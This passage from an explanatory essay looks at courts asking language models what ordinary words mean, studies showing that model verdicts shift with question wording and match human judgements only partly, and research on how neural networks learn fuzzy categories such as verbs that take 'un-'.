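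The majority responded with a question based on an earlier case, in which the court had held that the evidence was too thin to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT's answer was that such a car would probably have been worth between $3,000 and $5,000, and the majority took this as a sign that the model's certainty did not match the legal standard. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt". This time the answer was that it probably was, but that certainty depended on the car's condition and mileage. The two sides had found support in the same model by wording their questions differently.

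Both sides doubted that ChatGPT is a good proxy for common knowledge. Deahl pointed out that it could also name the forty-first element of the periodic table, which few people can. Judge Howard, who agreed with the majority, approved of his colleagues' use of the tool because they had not delegated the decision to it. He was more concerned that judges might enter confidential material into systems that train on it, and he noted that the D.C. courts had set up a task force on AI.

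### Nine ways to ask whether a claim is covered

Purushothama and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question matters. They put 138 short insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each dispute in nine ways. Some wordings asked whether the person was covered, and some whether the person was *not* covered. Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered options A and B. The disputes came from an earlier study by Waldon and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 American native speakers of English had judged whether a policy covered a loss. One dispute depended on whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory".

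Most of the models had little training beyond predicting the next word. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument relies on how much text models learn from. If that text were enough, these models should do well. Six of the 15 gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Across the nine wordings, a model's verdict stayed the same in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

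Coin flips would produce about as many, since nine flips all match once in 256 attempts. But the larger models were not answering at random. The table shows how many of the nine wordings led to a model's more common verdict on each dispute, along with the average for coin flips.

| Wordings with the same verdict | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 disputes | 25 disputes | 68 disputes |
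| 6 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| 7 | 57 | 78 | 19 |
| 8 | 63 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least eight wordings on about half the disputes. A model that misread just one wording, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered", would never give the same verdict for every wording, even if it understood the disputed word perfectly. People might stumble over that question too, and the participants in the original study answered only a simple version. The result therefore partly measures trouble with negation. Even so, a lawyer could try different wordings until the model gave a helpful answer. Newsom replied that lawyers can also choose the dictionary that suits them, and that judges should publish their questions along with the answers.

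According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and also found that models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation in answers may have been reasonable. Waldon and colleagues reversed models' answers by subtly changing Newsom's two queries, but they had designed the changes to do this.

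### How well the verdicts match people's

Even stable answers would be of little use to a court if ordinary speakers disagreed with them. Purushothama and colleagues therefore compared the models' answers with the share of people who considered each loss covered. They measured a model's leaning as the probability it gave to "covered" minus the probability it gave to "not covered". GPT-4 did best. With the plain question, its leaning accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers across the disputes. Llama 3.3 70B reached 52 per cent with the same wording, but with another wording its answers tended to run opposite to people's.

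For GPT-4, the slope and crossing point that the researchers report correspond to this line:

$$\text{share of people who say "covered"}\approx 0.565+0.26\,\Delta$$

The line predicts that about 83 per cent of people will say "covered" when GPT-4 puts all its probability on "covered" ($\Delta$ = 1), and that about 30 per cent will still say so when it puts all its probability on "not covered" ($\Delta$ = −1). Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating these probabilities as confidence, but a judge who gets only a "no" from the model would not know that three speakers in ten might say yes. Waldon and colleagues had also found that an earlier model, InstructGPT, overestimated consensus, though less so when given a few examples.

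GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong when most people agreed with each other. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people did. The question was how speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably one, but people may have focused more on the fact that paint is not water.

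When the researchers chose the cut-off for $\Delta$ that best fit the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority verdict in 83 per cent of the disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. Some of the errors may be due to chance in which people were surveyed, since each dispute had about 30 human judges. When opinion is evenly divided, the measured share has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so another 30 people could easily produce the opposite majority.

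In a study of real American cases, Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of the questions. He argues that models can track what laypeople think at least as well as courts do. This is a serious point in their favour, because judges otherwise usually rely on their own intuition. Purushothama and colleagues, who report his results, reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

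These models are now old. In a follow-up with new human judgements, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not match people's well. Better reasoning may help a model handle "not" correctly without bringing its judgements about a word's meaning any closer to those of ordinary speakers. One reason, Purushothama and colleagues suggest, is that a model asked about a word probably draws more on what people have written about its meaning, such as dictionary entries and forum arguments, than on how they use it. If so, a judge who turns to a model because the dictionaries disagree may get an answer that also comes from dictionaries.

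### Measuring where readers divide

A court might learn more from how far readers disagree than from a single verdict. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure this for laws, contracts and policies. They ask each reader whether a text permits a particular case and whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers that it permits the case and does not prohibit it scores 1, one who answers the reverse scores 0, and one whose answers don't settle the matter scores 0.5. If $x_k$ is the score of reader $k$, $\bar x$ the average over all $\ell$ readers and $s^2$ the variance between them, the disagreement about the case is

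$$d=4\,\bar x\,(1-\bar x)=\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}x_k(1-x_k)+4s^2$$

Suppose 30 people each give a definite answer about whether the trampoline is landscaping. If 28 say yes, $d$ is about 0.25. If 17 say yes, $d$ is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. As with the apple and the tomato, a "yes" from ChatGPT would match the majority in both cases but wouldn't show how much more divided people were in the second.

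The two terms on the right separate two kinds of borderline case. If every reader is undecided, $d$ is 1 and comes entirely from the first term. If half are sure of one answer and half are sure of the other, $d$ is also 1 but comes entirely from the second term. Newsom's repeated questions could at best show that a model's answers vary, not that speakers disagree.

Polling people about every disputed text would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues also tried simulated readers. GPT-5 invented difficult cases and a varied set of people with a stake in the policy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as each person. In one domain, university speech rules, the resulting scores correlated substantially with disagreement among real people. The method also distinguished texts that readers applied consistently from texts that only sounded clear. Asking a model to rate ambiguity directly failed to do this,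 which counts against one of Newsom's suggestions, to ask a model how confident it is in its interpretation.

These results are preliminary, and the scores depend on which cases and readers the researchers choose. The scores can only rank texts tested in the same way, so a court could not use a fixed score as the cutoff for when a word is too ambiguous. Yet disagreement can matter in law, since American courts may strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people of ordinary intelligence to understand.

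The insurance researchers could tell that GPT-4 was wrong about the paint because they had surveyed people. Newsom had no survey to check the models against in *Snell* and *Deleon*. A mistake would not necessarily come to light in a later case, because a court's reading of a word can bind later judges. In *Deleon*, he and Rosenbaum both thought that earlier decisions had misread "physically restrained", but both voted to uphold the longer prison sentence because those decisions were binding.

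## Learned representations and hand-written definitions

Judge Newsom felt that an in-ground trampoline wasn't landscaping but couldn't say why. A programmer writing a program to recognise landscaping would have to state the reason, because a hand-written program applies only the definitions its programmer gives it. A language model learns the word from examples of its use, so nobody has to define it. This suggests that hand-written programs will fail on distinctions nobody can state, while systems that learn might succeed. AI researchers argued over the two approaches long before large language models existed, and the verbs that take "un-" were one of their test cases.

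### Getting rules out of experts

Expert systems were programs that advised on a specialist subject by applying rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to work out which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its developers got the rules by interviewing doctors, running the program on cases and asking the doctors about its mistakes. This was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. More interviews could not always help, because a specialist who recognises a condition at a glance may have no rule to report, or may sincerely offer one that played no part in the decision.

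Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes the knowledge in programs with hand-written rules as explicit. The rules are in the code or in a database, so someone with access can find the rule behind an answer and change it. Her example is Cyc, whose developers set out to write down common sense.

Hand-written rules can allow for degrees. MYCIN's developers gave each rule a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and a programmer could likewise define "game" by a weighted list of features. Someone other than the expert can also work out the rule, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for chick sexing. But a programmer can't write down a boundary that neither experts nor outsiders have managed to state. For the "un-" verbs, linguists could name features that seemed to matter but could not say how they combine, which a network might learn from examples.

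### The past-tense debate

The best-known early attempt to replace a rule with learning dealt with a rule that people can easily state, that English verbs regularly form the past tense by adding "-ed". *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985) describes a network built to imitate how children learn the past tense. Children start with a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and get them right. Later they say "comed" or "camed", even if they used to say "came", and they can turn an invented verb, "rick", into "ricked". Eventually the correct irregular forms return. Many researchers took the middle stage as evidence that children had learned the rule, though no child could recite it.

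On one version of that view, the rule is written in the mind in a place or code that only the language system can access. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that it isn't written anywhere. They borrowed a comparison with the honeycomb, whose regular cells form because balls of wax press against each other. A rule describes the pattern, but the process that produces the pattern doesn't contain that rule.

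A neural network received the sounds of a verb's basic form and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. During training, it also received the correct answer, which it used to adjust the connections between the two sets of sounds. *Learning Words in Time* recounts that the network learned both regular and irregular verbs and formed the correct past tense of many verbs it had never seen. It also treated some irregular verbs as regular, as children do.

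Pinker and Prince criticized the model at length in *On Language and Connectionism*. Its childlike errors had begun when Rumelhart and McClelland abruptly expanded the training vocabulary from ten verbs, most of them irregular, to 420, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince objected that children's vocabularies don't change like that. The network also worked only from sound, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Some of its answers for new verbs were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed".

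Pinker and his colleagues argued that people have a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson say this account predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that they apply it uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that brain damage can affect the rule while sparing the memory. The network account predicts the opposite on all three points. Both sides accepted that a rule describes most past tenses but disagreed about whether people use that rule to produce them, so the debate could not show whether a network can learn a distinction that nobody can state.

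### Networks that learned "un-"

The "un-" verbs are a better test. Li and MacWhinney (1996, *In Search of the Hidden Meaning*) chose them because they thought no explicit rule describes them. For each of 160 verbs, their network received the ratings on 20 features of meaning that Ambridge later reused. It passed these ratings through six internal units and classified the verb as taking "un-", "dis-" (as in "disassemble") or no prefix. In training, the network received the correct prefix for each verb, but no description of what verbs with that prefix have in common.

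Li and MacWhinney's network classified between 50 and 75 per cent of the "un-" verbs correctly, depending on how they trained it. It also produced errors such as "unsqueeze", "unpress" and "unbury", which they matched with errors that children make. A network that had only memorised which prefix each verb takes would have given "squeeze" none, so this one must have been responding to something that "squeeze" shares with the "un-" verbs. A version that received only the verbs' sounds could not learn the task, so the network needed information about their meanings.

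Ambridge and colleagues describe several failures. In one simulation, the network learned about three-quarters of the "un-" verbs and of the verbs without a prefix, but only 15 per cent of the "dis-" verbs. When "dis-" verbs entered the training earlier, it learned more of them, but only 51 per cent of the "un-" verbs and 25 per cent of the verbs without a prefix. The boundary it learned therefore depended heavily on the order of the examples. The network also had great difficulty unlearning errors like "unsqueeze". Li and MacWhinney did not test it on verbs that it had not seen in training.

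To address these problems, Ambridge and colleagues built a second network with the same 20 features and one extra input, which they switched on when a speaker would want to express a reversal. With the extra input on, the network at first predicted a prefix for 55 per cent of the verbs that take none. By the end of training, it did so for only about 10 per cent. When the researchers held back a quarter of the verbs from training, the network also generalised to those.

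They compared the model's output for the "un-" forms with ratings from 20 adults and found a correlation of 0.68 to 0.73. They considered this close to the limit, because the ratings of two groups of ten adults had correlated at 0.76. But an average of all 20 ratings contains less noise than an average of ten, and a perfect model could have reached about 0.93. Much of the correlation came from separating the verbs that take "un-" from those that don't. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.30 among the verbs that take no prefix, though people still find some of these forms worse than others, such as "untalk" compared with "unturn". There was no significant correlation among the verbs that take "un-", but people rated nearly all of those forms as fine, so there was little variation to predict.

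Both networks still depended on 20 features that linguists had chosen by hand. A critic could say that the networks succeeded only because their designers had already found the relevant parts of the answer. Li (1999), in *Generalization, Representation, and Recovery in a Self-Organizing Feature-Map Model of Language Acquisition*, therefore replaced the features with an early kind of embedding, which represented each verb as 100 numbers calculated from the words that occur near it in large collections of text.

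Li's network had one map for the sounds of words and another for their meanings. Similar words came to occupy nearby places on each map, and links grew stronger between places that were active at the same time. Li trained the network on "un-" together with the verbs that take it, but gave it no corrections. Li then introduced 25 new verbs, including "grip" and "tighten", to see whether the network would make childlike errors and recover from them, and concluded that this kind of learning can account for both. Li argued that the class of verbs that take "un-" had seemed intangible because its members differ in how many of the relevant features they have, how strongly they have them and how much those features overlap. A network can learn such a pattern, which is hard to capture with traditional analysis.

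### When a network has tacit knowledge of a rule

A network that sorts every verb correctly may still not be following the rule we have in mind. Budding describes a network that tells cats from dogs. It might check whether the ears are pointed or floppy, or whether the pupils are slitted or round, and both rules give the same answers on ordinary pictures. The philosopher W. V. Quine earlier raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. If several sets of rules fit what people say, and people can't report any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the right one.

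The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) answered that the right rule must correspond to how the system works inside. He set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which we can apply to a network that judges "un-" forms:

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Here the inputs stand for verbs, and the output stands for the verdict that the "un-" form is acceptable.
2. Causal systematicity: a single internal state or mechanism must be the common cause of all the verdicts that the rule covers. The same state must lead the network to accept "untie", "unwrap" and "unfold".
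3. Syntactic structure: the inputs that the rule covers must share a physical property that engages this common cause. For example, the input patterns for "tie", "wrap" and "fold" might all switch on the same unit. Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.

Causal systematicity is the main condition, and it distinguishes between networks that behave identically. Suppose network A accepts all three verbs because of one internal state, while network B has a separate stored entry for each verb. We switch off whatever made each network accept "untie" and test both networks on all three verbs again.

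| Form | Both networks before | Network A after | Network B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| untie | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| unwrap | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| unfold | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| rewrite | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Only network A has tacit knowledge of the rule. Its response to "rewrite" also matters, because if the damage made it reject every word, we could conclude nothing about "un-". As Budding reads him, Davies does not require that anyone can say what the common cause represents. A network could therefore meet his conditions for tacit knowledge of a distinction that nobody can state.

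### Davies's objection and Budding's reply

Davies denied that networks of the usual kind meet the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern spread over many units that changes with context, so "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from "coffee" in "drinking coffee". If no pattern is common to all the relevant inputs, nothing guarantees that those inputs engage the same mechanism. Some supporters of networks also rejected the idea of tacit rules. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), their standard view was that a theory such as a grammar describes an idealised part of what a network does, but that the network does not work by knowing the theory, even tacitly.

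Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. In a language model, inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, and she argues that this closeness can take the place of an identical shared property by causing the same mechanism to process those inputs. Davies's example is easier for a transformer than Budding suggests, because "coffee" starts with the same list of numbers in every context.

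A category with no word for its members is a harder case, and similar embeddings may not be enough to identify it. "Lock" and "close" probably have similar embeddings, but people accept "unlock" and balk at "unclose". If similarity alone determined which mechanism a verb engages, the model would tend to treat the two verbs alike. Budding acknowledges the difficulty of confirming that a model processes similar inputs along the same path, so she relies mainly on experiments that intervene inside a model.

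The most important of these is by Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT-J, an early open model, stores facts. They disrupted its activations until it no longer completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to the middle-layer steps that transform each token's list separately. They then changed the weights of one such step to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, which is the pattern of network A. Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

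She also reports a serious difficulty. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't necessarily show where the original cause is, or that there was only one. Another reason for doubt is that Meng and colleagues made their edit at the end of the name "Eiffel Tower", which also appears in the paraphrases. The edit could have carried over because of the shared name, even if the model had previously handled each sentence separately. In contrast, the prefix shared by "untie", "unwrap" and "unfold" can't distinguish the acceptable verbs, because "unclose" has it too.

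### A test for a fuzzy category

To test causal systematicity for the "un-" verbs, researchers could use half of the verbs to look for a candidate state, then suppress that state while the model judges the other half. If the state is a common cause, the model should stop distinguishing good "un-" forms from bad ones for all the verbs in the second half, but still judge "re-" forms as before. Suppressing a random direction by the same amount would show whether any disturbance has this effect. Borderline verbs would be especially informative, because weakening the state slightly should change the model's judgments of them before it changes its judgment of "untie".

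Lepori and colleagues came fairly close to running such a test on the plausibility of events, a concept that also has blurred boundaries. They added a vector to a model's activations and examined how the model then continued sentences. They did not examine whether the model's verdicts on borderline cases changed together, so the result does not establish that the vector is a common cause of those verdicts.

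Some concepts might fail Davies's test even in someone who uses them perfectly. If Wittgenstein was right about games, chess and throwing a ball against a wall count as games for different reasons. A network could sort games exactly as people do by using several mechanisms, none of which is involved in every verdict. When people compare new cases with instances they remember, their verdicts might not have a single common cause either. Failing the test would then show that no single rule guides the sorting, but the person or network could still have a good grasp of the concept.

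### What learning does not guarantee

A boundary that a system learned from our examples, without anyone programming it, may still differ from ours. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so high test scores had not revealed the problem. One of the networks that learned "un-" went wrong in a different way, by continuing to accept "unsqueeze" although this contradicted its training data. Learning from examples removes the need for a definition, but we still have to compare the learned boundary with people's judgements, especially on cases unlike those in training.

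A learned distinction may also be easy to state. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik combined existing rules about molecular biology with networks that learned from data, then translated the trained networks into rules that experts could understand. These rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and better than those from a method that refined the original rules directly. The networks may have been unusually easy to translate back into rules because they started from rules. But GPT-4 could also often state a simple rule it had worked out from coloured shapes.

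Anyone could write out the weights behind Ambridge's score for the "un-" verbs, but hardly anyone could use them while talking. Budding distinguishes a structure that is hard to find inside a network from one that nobody could describe even in principle. She adds that whether a structure can be described depends partly on the vocabulary available, because technical terms may describe a structure that everyday words can't.

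Developers have also brought written definitions back into the training of language models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using principles written in ordinary English, then trains on the results. People have to write these principles, as they had to write MYCIN's rules, but the principles can be much vaguer. MYCIN's rules had to specify which findings counted as evidence of an infection, whereas a principle can tell a model to avoid harmful replies without defining "harmful". The model then has to apply whatever boundary it has learned for that word, even to borderline cases that the principle's writers never considered.
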